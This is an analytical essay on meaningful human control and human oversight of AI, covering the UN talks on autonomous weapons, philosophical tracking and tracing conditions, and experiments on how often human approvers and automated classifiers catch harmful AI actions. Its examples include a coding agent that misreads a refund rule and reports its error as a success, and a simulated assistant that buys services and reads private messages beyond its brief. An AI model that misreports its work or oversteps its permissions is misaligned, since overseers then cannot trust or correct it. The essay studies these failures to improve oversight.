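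The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then 76 states had backed the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, but the text had changed again in the last week. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and Russia said that each state should decide for itself on the forms and methods of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye gave the text's wording as "control and human judgment", where "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Türkiye added that these words set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

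The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the members agreed to hold further talks to develop rules within two years but left open whether those rules would be binding. After 13 years, the demand for human control has wide support but no treaty, and states still disagree about what it would require of them.

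### Responsibility without a machine

The fullest theory of meaningful human control comes from two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they thought that policymakers and engineers were trying to write rules for something nobody had properly explained. They proposed starting with responsibility in everyday life, where no machine is involved, and then extending it to machines.

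They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 theory is *compatibilist*. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. This matters for machines because, if responsibility required a special human power that escapes causation, people might lose responsibility whenever they delegated a decision to a machine. A compatibilist can instead ask what kind of process produced the action.

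Fischer and Ravizza call the kind of control that responsibility requires *guidance control*. In one of their examples, a learner steers a car to the right. The instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if the learner had tried to go left. The learner therefore couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she did steer it. Guidance control depends on the process that actually led to the action, and this process has to meet two conditions.

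Meaningful human control must be *responsive to reasons*. Given strong reasons to act differently, the person would recognise them and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may recognise that they ought to go out and help a person in the street, but be unable to act on that reason.

The process must also be *the person's own*. This means they believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Brainwashing breaks this condition because the behaviour then responds to somebody else's reasons. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin still meets it, because they chose the random method and remain responsible for the result.

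Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a machine as part of the process by which people act. For a commander's decision, that process includes the commander's mind, the orders, the software and the weapon. The two conditions, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, apply to the whole process, and they call these broader versions *tracking* and *tracing*, respectively.

### Tracking

A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behavior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make this definition precise.

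Suppose you are watching Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While you make coffee it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You see him win, turn off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play resumes later and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know. Nozick's explanation is that a person knows something only if four things hold:

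1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

The tennis viewer fails the third. Had Federer lost after the rain, they would still have thought he'd won.

The same test exposes machines that are right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but turned out to be tracking the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

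Meaningful human control requires tracking, which means that the system responds to both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. A weapon system, for example, has to respond to whether there are children near a target, and its attack has to stop if the people in charge have good grounds to call it off. No real system manages this every time, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be, and that threshold can differ between uses. A care robot should respond to signs of distress more readily than a robot in a shop.

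### Tracing

Tracing starts from cases in which someone is responsible for a result they couldn't control when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because the crash traces back to their earlier choice to drink when they knew they would be driving. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the crash would trace back to the stranger.

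Machines complicate this because many people design, deploy or use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one of these people. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

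Their example shows why it matters that one person meets both tests. The programmers of a weapon know exactly how limited it is but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to decide sensibly. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody trained them properly. Everyone means well, and together they have all the knowledge they need, but no individual has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. This leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

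Tracing is meant to help prevent accidents as well as identify who is to blame afterwards. A person who understands the weapon and expects to answer for it has both the means and the motive to prevent one.

### The refund rule again

The online shop's faulty refund rule counted 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. This case is small enough to check both conditions by hand.

The shop made the rule to give customers 30 days to decide once they have the goods. We can test for tracking by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the decision changes accordingly. If a parcel arrives 11 days late, the last day for a refund should move by 11 days, but in the faulty code it doesn't move. The code responds to something that usually accompanies the right answer, like the snow behind the wolves, so it looks correct as long as parcels arrive on the day of the order.

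The same test applies to the process that lets code into the product. Ines, who approves from the title, would have approved the change whether or not it was right, so nothing in her part of the process responds to the shop's reason. When the agent gets the rule right, Tom correctly believes the change is sound, and the agent's summary and the passing tests give him grounds for that belief. But he would have believed the same thing if the agent had misread the rule, so his correct approvals are partly luck, like the tennis viewer's belief. Ruth's test would have failed on the faulty code, so her belief tracks the facts, at least for late deliveries.

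A reviewer needs to meet both the third and fourth of Nozick's conditions for knowledge. The reviewer's detection rate measures the third, which is how often the reviewer doesn't believe a bad change is good. The share of good changes the reviewer approves corresponds to the fourth.

The tracing condition can fail in the shop just as it did with the weapon. Engineers at the company that built the agent know it sometimes misreads a rule and then describes its mistake as a success, but they don't see the shop's refunds as their responsibility. Ines knows that her name is on the approval and that the shop will come to her if something goes wrong, but she thinks the agent is more reliable than it is. Adding a second approver like Ines would still leave no one who both understands how the agent fails and knows they are responsible for the refunds.

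Whether Ines was "in the position to understand" the file, as the definition requires, depends on her employer as well as on her. She could have opened the file, which might be enough if she has three changes to review in a day and knows the language they are written in. But if she has 60 changes and six hours, she has six minutes for each, including the time it takes to find the policy. The shop can then hardly say that she was in a position to understand all of them.

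### Control from a distance

On this account, a person can control a system without being in its loop. Suppose the shop's software automatically runs Ruth's test on every change and blocks any that fail. If the agent makes the same mistake about delivery dates while Ruth is on holiday, the test fails and the faulty rule stays out. The result still follows the shop's reasons and traces back to someone who understood the danger, even though nobody approved or vetoed the change.

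Ines, meanwhile, can stand at the gate all week, with the power to stop every change, and control very little.

Lawyers and ethicists disagree about how directly humans must control weapons. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders can keep enough control without this if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, because they will then deploy the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that procedures are enough. Before deployment, a general would have to assess the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to obey the laws of war in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could shut the weapon down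 at once, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators are trained. Requiring a general to consider all this doesn't ensure that the general is able to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a weapon of the kind available in 2018 would be outside meaningful human control if it started attacks by itself in an unpredictable setting.

The account therefore partly supports the software factories that ban human review, since reading the code is only one way to make a product respond to human reasons. But these factories still have to show that they maintain their control, because control from a distance weakens without upkeep. If the shop extends its refund period to 45 days and nobody updates Ruth's test, the test will block the right code and pass the old code. If Ruth leaves and nobody remembers what the test was for, a future agent may suggest deleting it, and the remaining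 staff may see no reason to refuse. The code might still behave correctly, but its behaviour would no longer trace back to anyone at the shop who understands it.

People can also gain control by changing what the system has to deal with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of self-driving cars that can't safely handle cyclists, which a city could keep under control by giving them separate lanes. The shop could similarly keep its agent out of the files that determine what customers are owed.

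### From theory to checklists

"Track the relevant reasons" is hard advice for an engineer to follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), including van den Hoven, tried to turn the theory into things a team can build. Their paper, *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, lists four properties and illustrates them with self-driving cars and hiring software.

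- **A stated moral domain.** The people in charge define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and keep it within them. For the shop's agent, tidying code might be inside the domain and changing what customers are owed outside it.
- **Compatible pictures.** The person and the AI each have an adequate representation of the other and of the situation they share. If the agent takes "30 days" to run from the order while Ines takes it to run from delivery, they lack this, and neither can tell.
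- **Responsibility in proportion.** The responsibility a person bears matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- **Explicit links.** One can connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

An approval step that is only a button does badly on these properties. It sets no domain and doesn't align the two pictures. The log links each change to a person, which is half of the last property, but it can't show that the person was aware of much. The button can also worsen proportion by adding to Ines's responsibility without adding to her ability, so a shop that introduces one may end up further from meaningful control than before.

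*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the overseer instead of the whole system. It draws on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, and sets out four conditions a person must meet for oversight to be effective. The table compares these conditions with an approval step alone.

| What the overseer needs | What the condition means | What a bare approval step supplies |
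|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does or what comes of it | Usually this, if a refusal really stops the work |
| Epistemic access | The person understands enough of the situation to judge it | Only what the screen happens to show |
| Self-control | The person can act on their own judgment | Nothing against tiredness or pressure |
| Fitting intentions | The person's aims suit the role | Nothing against a wish to clear the queue |

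So a bare approval step meets at most one of the four conditions. If Ines's manager merges the changes she rejects, her rejections have no causal power. If she can only accept or reject changes, she may approve a doubtful one because rejecting it would delay a fix that customers need today.

The last two conditions are easy to overlook because the usual remedy for poor review is to give the reviewer more information. If Ruth has her test and an hour for each change, but her bonus depends on how many changes she merges, she still has the power and the knowledge. Whether she uses them depends on her intentions, which a better screen won't change.

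The two lists have slightly different purposes. Sterz and colleagues describe a single overseer, so their conditions suit an organization that has already decided to have a reviewer and wants to know whether that person can do the job. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an arrangement of people and machines, and an organization could meet their conditions without a reviewer.

### Whose reasons?

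The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but people want different things. The shop's manager might want fewer refunds than its customers do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires only that the reasons belong to people somewhere along the chain, such as users, designers or legislators.

They accept an uncomfortable result of this view. A commander who knows that a weapon can't obey the laws of war, and uses it anyway in an unlawful attack for military advantage, has meaningful human control over it. The weapon did what the commander wanted, and the attack traces back to a person who understood it. By the same reasoning, a shop that deliberately programmed its software to cheat customers would be in full control of the cheating.

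They reply that control and goodness are different, and that a theory of control shouldn't be expected to supply both. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is useful to be able to say that the cheating shop is culpable *because* it was in control. But the reply makes "under meaningful human control" a much weaker assurance than it sounds. A customer who hears the phrase probably assumes that the system respects their interests, which the theory doesn't require.

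*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress with a distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between *proximal* reasons, which are close to a particular action, such as a driver's intention to brake now, and *distal* reasons, which are broader, such as the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every proximal reason and still fail the distal one, by driving fast when its owner cares more about arriving safely. The shop's coding agent has the same fault. It simplified the refund check as instructed, but it failed the distal reason, the shop's promise to its customers, which nobody had put in the instruction.

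Human employees usually learn such reasons from colleagues and from years on the job, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues think no one can rely on this with an AI agent. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour from a research leader to students, journalists and collaborators, who are owed different degrees of confidentiality. Reviewing each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Instead, she has to write down in advance her broader commitments and when the agent must hand a message back to her, then revise these instructions after seeing what it did.

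Sorting reasons by distance still doesn't settle whether the manager's or the customer's should prevail. That requires a standard from outside the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use one for self-driving cars, which they think should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities rather than one driver's private reading of them. The shop's published promise settles the matter in its case, as the law does for a benefits office. Where there is neither, somebody has to decide whose interests the system should serve before the tracking condition can be applied.

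### How much understanding?

The tracing condition requires an understanding of what the system can do and what its effects may be. It doesn't require a full understanding of how a large language model arrives at its output. Nobody has that, so if control required it, no one could control any system built on such a model. Pilots meet a similar standard. They rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work they couldn't repeat, but they can be expected to check, before entering the cockpit, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, or to have somebody check for them. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that users of any such system have this duty, and that its designers have a matching duty not to make the check unreasonably difficult.

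For a reviewer of AI-written code, that would mean knowing the kinds of mistakes the agent makes, which of them its own tests tend to miss, and what would happen to customers if one got through. This takes much less knowledge than understanding the model, but Tom doesn't have nearly that much.

A harder problem is that one person may not be able to hold all the understanding that control requires. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) describes how an ordinary air strike works. Analysts select the target, lawyers review it, and specialists choose the bomb and estimate the damage to civilians. A pilot then releases a guided bomb at coordinates and may never see what is there. Judged alone, the pilot looks much like the person with the fire button. Ekelhof argues that the military controls the use of force through the whole process, and that it is a mistake to focus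 the debate on the last person in it.

This fits well with the idea of control from a distance, but it is harder to reconcile with tracing, which requires one person who understands the possible effects and accepts responsibility for them. If each specialist understands only a part, that person might be the commander, who understands the effects at the level of detail a commander needs. Another option is to relax the condition and let a group satisfy it together. The case of the programmers and the commanders shows the danger of this, since they also had all the necessary knowledge between them. A group would at least need some way of getting each person's knowledge to whoever acts on it, and the theory offers little guidance on how to do that.

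Large software products are closer to Ekelhof's air strike than to Ruth and her test. A payments engineer, a security specialist and a lawyer may each understand a different reason why a change is dangerous, and the person who approves it may be someone else. Requiring one person to grasp every detail would rule out most software that companies already run, whether or not AI wrote it. It seems more reasonable to require that, for each serious risk, someone understands it and can stop a change that raises it.

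### Is the term too vague to use?

Crootof (2016) argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that the phrase was popular partly because it was vague. States with very different policies could all support it because each could read its own policy into it. The UN talks since then support this argument. Delegations agreed while the wording was general, then fought over paragraphs once it began to impose obligations.

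Crootof wanted to keep the phrase "meaningful human control", but she worried that some readings of it could undermine the existing laws of war, for example by requiring a human decision where a machine would have distinguished civilians from soldiers more accurately. She proposed using existing humanitarian law as a minimum standard, so that no reading of "control" could permit less protection than people already have. The same approach can work outside war. A bank's or hospital's definition of human control shouldn't give customers or patients less protection than existing rules do.

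Linda Eggert's criticism concerns what "meaningful human control" is supposed to achieve. Wilson and colleagues summarise it as three problems, of compliance, dignity and responsibility, which they also see in healthcare, finance and transport. These correspond to the three standard objections to autonomous weapons: that they will break the laws of war, that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide who dies, and that nobody will be responsible. People often present human control as the answer to all three, but it isn't obvious that one kind of control could answer them all.

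Adding a person who can overrule a machine might reduce compliance if the machine follows the rules more reliably than people do. Dignity seems to require something different. The victim of an attack is not clearly treated with more respect because a distant officer understood the weapon's error rate, and someone who thinks machines should never make such decisions will want a person to make this one. Only responsibility closely fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which they built from an account of responsibility. An organisation that promises human control ought to say which of these it has in mind, because Ruth's automatic test might secure compliance in a shop but would do nothing for an applicant who wants a human being to hear her case.

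The complaint of vagueness is stronger against the slogan than against the theory. Courts apply standards that are no more exact, such as "reasonable care", by building up decisions about particular cases. Tracking, at least, can be tested. The shop can slip a change with a known fault into Ines's queue to see whether she stops it, and a sound change to see whether she lets it through. It can repeat this with different faults until it has a rate for each. The test won't settle how high the rates should be or whose reasons the refund rule ought to serve, but in an afternoon or two it would show whether having Ines in charge of the code makes any difference to it.

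## How often do approvers catch a bad output in experiments?

Anthropic has run a large version of the test the shop could run on Ines. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. The company tested whether this protects users better than an automated check would, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, with no real project at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

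Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. The automated check, a classifier that evaluates each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 per cent is only about two points either way. The bigger doubt is whether the testers behaved like real users. They had no stake in the project, and programmers whose own work is on the machine may read more carefully. But people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and dangerous commands in real use may be less obvious than those in the trial. The rate for real users could therefore be higher or lower.

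The fall during the session may have happened because testers grew tired of reading prompts. But someone who approves everything unread also gets through more prompts, so the testers who had seen 50 may have been careless from the start. Random timing of the dangerous prompt would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment at random.

Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the check the default. It does not report how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a detection rate means little without this false-alarm rate. Some indirect evidence suggests that the false-alarm rate is low. At Gusto, one of the customers Anthropic describes, only about 10 per cent of sessions included any block, and a session can contain dozens of commands.

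### What an approval is worth

The earlier calculation for the refund rule assumed a reviewer who never rejects good work. Without that assumption, let *p* be the share of outputs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. The chance that an approved output is bad is then

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous and *f* is 3 per cent. The 3 per cent is an assumption, though users of Claude Code reject about 3 per cent of permission prompts in everyday use. At the testers' detection rate of 13.6 per cent, approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1 per cent to about 0.89 per cent. At the automated check's detection rate of 89 per cent, approval lowers it to about 0.11 per cent.

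The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the number of bad outputs for each good one. Approval multiplies the odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). If *d* and *f* are equal, this is 1, and approval leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who rejected 5 per cent of all prompts at random would catch 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, the same share the testers caught after 50 prompts. If *f* is larger than *d*, approved outputs are more likely to be bad than unreviewed ones.

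A reviewer with the testers' detection rate and this assumed *f* would stop about 14 dangerous commands and 297 harmless ones out of 10,000. With about 22 false alarms for every dangerous command stopped, a sensible reviewer might conclude that stopping the agent is usually a mistake.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured both rates by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones, so their *f* was 5.9 per cent.

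The table puts these rates into the formula, still supposing that 1 output in 100 is bad.

| Reviewer | Bad outputs caught (*d*) | Good outputs rejected (*f*) | Chance that an approved output is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 1.00% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | about 5% | 3% (assumed) | 0.98% |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.89% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.43% |
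| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 3% (assumed) | 0.11% |

The 0.43 per cent probably makes approvers look better than they would in practice. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were excessive, and people might catch a smaller share if only one in a hundred were. But some of the misses may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

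Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, telling the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who approved every action one by one. They had mostly chosen "ask", and they said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval. Yan also found that participants in every group felt they had a lot of control.

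### Doctors and a failing classifier

A doctor making a diagnosis has been trained for the task and has more reason to concentrate than a user who takes a moment to approve a command. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI system helping a doctor begins to fail.

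The researchers recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI classifier. The researchers told participants that the classifier had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its advice so that it was right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, then 50 per cent, and finally none.

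Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to judge each recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of requirement *cognitive forcing*. It is meant to make people think about the evidence before the AI's answer can influence them.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten. The AI was wrong in all of the last ten, so participants overruled 58 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

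In the last ten cases, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the answer first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, the result offers little, if any, support for the idea that judging first protects people.

The initial answers of the group that judged first also show what participants could do without the AI. These answers did not get significantly worse over the 40 cases, but the group's final answers did. By the end, participants were giving up correct diagnoses they had already written down to agree with an AI that was always wrong, even though they had the evidence and skill to do better.

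After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned noticing that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Participants' trust in the AI declined, but their confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

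A real classifier is unlikely to go from good to always wrong within 40 patients, as this one did. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. This might have confused people, but their initial answers did not get worse. The participants also worked in quiet rooms without patients to attend to, so the task could be harder in a busy clinic.

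Other studies of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that it can reduce overreliance on AI. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial with medical students in which it did not reduce diagnostic errors, though that trial predates today's AI systems. Its effect may depend on whether people have a reason to stand by their first answer after the machine disagrees.

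The detection rate is not unusual for medicine. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms overruled between 52 and 67 per cent of a computer's wrong advice. Doctors' performance looks much the same two decades later, although the technology has changed a great deal.

### Recruiters who knew about the bias

Most of the doctors never realised that their AI had failed, so a warning might help. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried something similar with discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to.

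The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

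The professionals followed both systems to the same extent. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often rejected the AI's recommendations, but they didn't reject more of them when the system was discriminatory. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*.

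If we treat the generic AI's advice as bad and the fair AI's as good, *d* and *f* in the formula were about equal, so we could learn almost nothing from a professional's agreement about which kind of advice it was. This is a simplification, because much of the generic advice was harmless. An auditor who saw only how often the professionals overruled the AI would probably have thought they were supervising it closely.

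But they may not have been trying to prevent discrimination. They were paid according to how well a chosen applicant performed, with no reward for fairness. Thirteen of them later took part in interviews and workshops, where they tended to put their company's interests above their own idea of what was fair. They also wanted better guidance on when to overrule an AI. An employer that wants its staff to catch discrimination would have to tell them that this is part of the job and treat it that way.

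EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In a University of Washington experiment, a simulated AI advised participants on whom to interview from a list that included equally qualified candidates of different races. The participants' choices reflected the bias in the advice, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

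### Reviewers of AI-written code

Experiments on code review give less direct evidence. The most useful experiment would plant faults in AI-written changes, give the changes to working programmers and count how many they rejected. Recent studies have done parts of this.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment that comes closest to measuring this. In it, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a small code revision, which was either correct or incorrect and was labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which is when a team most needs its reviewers.

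In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, a study at Microsoft, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted faults. Each piece was labelled with the programmer's job title, junior or senior, and whether they had used AI. The AI label made no difference to how engineers rated the code, but they rated identical code higher when it carried a senior title.

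The researchers didn't report how many of the faults the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments, even on the faulty code, and the researchers then required at least one comment from later participants. This rule prevents empty responses but doesn't show whether anyone understood the code. An employer who required a comment before each approval would have the same problem.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 programmers reviewing Python files. People had written all the code, but labels said that AI had generated some of it. The programmers spent longer looking at the parts labelled as AI-generated, up to 60 per cent longer where the code was complex. The distances their eyes jumped, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change.

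Those files had planted faults too, but the researchers chose not to score who found them. Earlier eye-tracking research had linked time spent on faulty code with finding more faults, so the extra time may have been useful. Rahman and colleagues describe another small experiment, with 28 students, in which telling participants that code came from a language model led them to check it more in some ways and repair it better. But the students had to fix the code, and a reviewer who only has to click "approve" can stop much sooner.

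Programmers' own reports are more encouraging. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1 per cent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. They may well be sincere, and a survey about whole pull requests isn't directly comparable with an experiment on short pieces of code. But care in one task doesn't always carry over to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved some kind of agent action without looking closely.

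### Why people miss errors

Fading attention is the simplest explanation for the results with permission prompts. People stop reading the same kind of message when they see it repeatedly, as security researchers observed with computer warnings long before AI agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn designers in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, based on that research and their own interviews with practitioners. A tool that learned from such approvals could start allowing things its user had never really decided to allow.

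Approvers are probably more likely to miss a bad output when bad outputs are rare. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, someone who always clicks "allow" is right 99 per cent of the time and finishes sooner than someone who checks each one. They get no sign that the habit is dangerous until they allow a harmful one, and they may not notice even then.

The rarity of bad actions doesn't fully explain why approvers miss them. For 44 of Yan's participants, a model handled eight of the necessary actions, and the participants reviewed the other ten actions, seven of which were excessive. Bad actions made up a larger share of what they reviewed than they did for participants who reviewed every action. Yet they blocked 53.9 per cent of the bad actions, compared with 59.6 per cent in the other group.

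*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It could explain why a doctor who sees "normal" on the screen then hears a normal heartbeat. But the participants who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer had no AI answer to anchor them, and they still followed the wrong advice. Automation bias is a better explanation for them, because their own diagnosis was evidence against the AI's answer and they gave it too little weight.

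Automation bias isn't universal either: the recruiters and bankers ignored a lot of good advice. People can apparently trust a machine too much and too little, sometimes in the same job. A warning to "trust the AI less" might only make them reject more outputs, good and bad, raising both *f* and *d*.

A reviewer of AI-written code can approve a change that passes its tests without understanding the code, a difficulty that may not arise with a dangerous command or a heartbeat. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. He calls this a "control gate".

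The reviewer may also believe they understand it. Spinellis cites the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they can explain a mechanism until they have to. Psychologists found it by asking students how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work. Tom might think he understands the shop's refund code after reading it once, and discover otherwise only if someone asks him what happens when a parcel arrives late.

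Fluent output strengthens the illusion. Spinellis argues that when a person makes a mistake, a reviewer who thinks differently can often see that something is off. Language models produce what is likely to come next, so their faulty code tends to look like correct code. The refund change had a sensible title and a tidy function, and its one wrong word, "order", is a normal word to find in an online shop.

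Spinellis applies general psychology to code review and hasn't measured how many faults reviewers miss because code reads fluently. The finding that complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions fits his argument, but it could also mean simply that complex code is hard to read, whoever wrote it. Testing which explanation is right would require an experiment comparing equally complex faulty code written in fluent and awkward styles.

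### When people improve on the machine

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine lists cases in which oversight worked, including drivers who took over when their self-driving car was getting into danger and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. The drivers could see the road without the car's help, so they had independent evidence of the danger. But in the writers' own experiment, people kept following poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

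*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This may be because someone who is good at a task is more likely to know when to ignore advice about it.

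The heart-sound trial shows that people can be better than an AI at a task and still do worse with its help than without it. In the first ten cases, the AI was 90 per cent accurate and the participants using it were 81 per cent accurate, so their involvement made the results worse. After that, the AI's accuracy dropped, and the participants did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it. Perhaps they would have known when to ignore it if someone responsible for testing it at the hospital had told them about the drop.

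Human review can also help when the person and the machine make different mistakes, which is also why Monperrus preferred reviewing agents based on different models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes the same argument about doctors who use language models. Even a mediocre reviewer can be worth having if they catch what the machine misses.

Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, about 5 per cent. Of the 937 that it caught, they refused 137, or about 15 per cent. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore harder for people to catch too. Blocking a command whenever either the classifier or the tester objected would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

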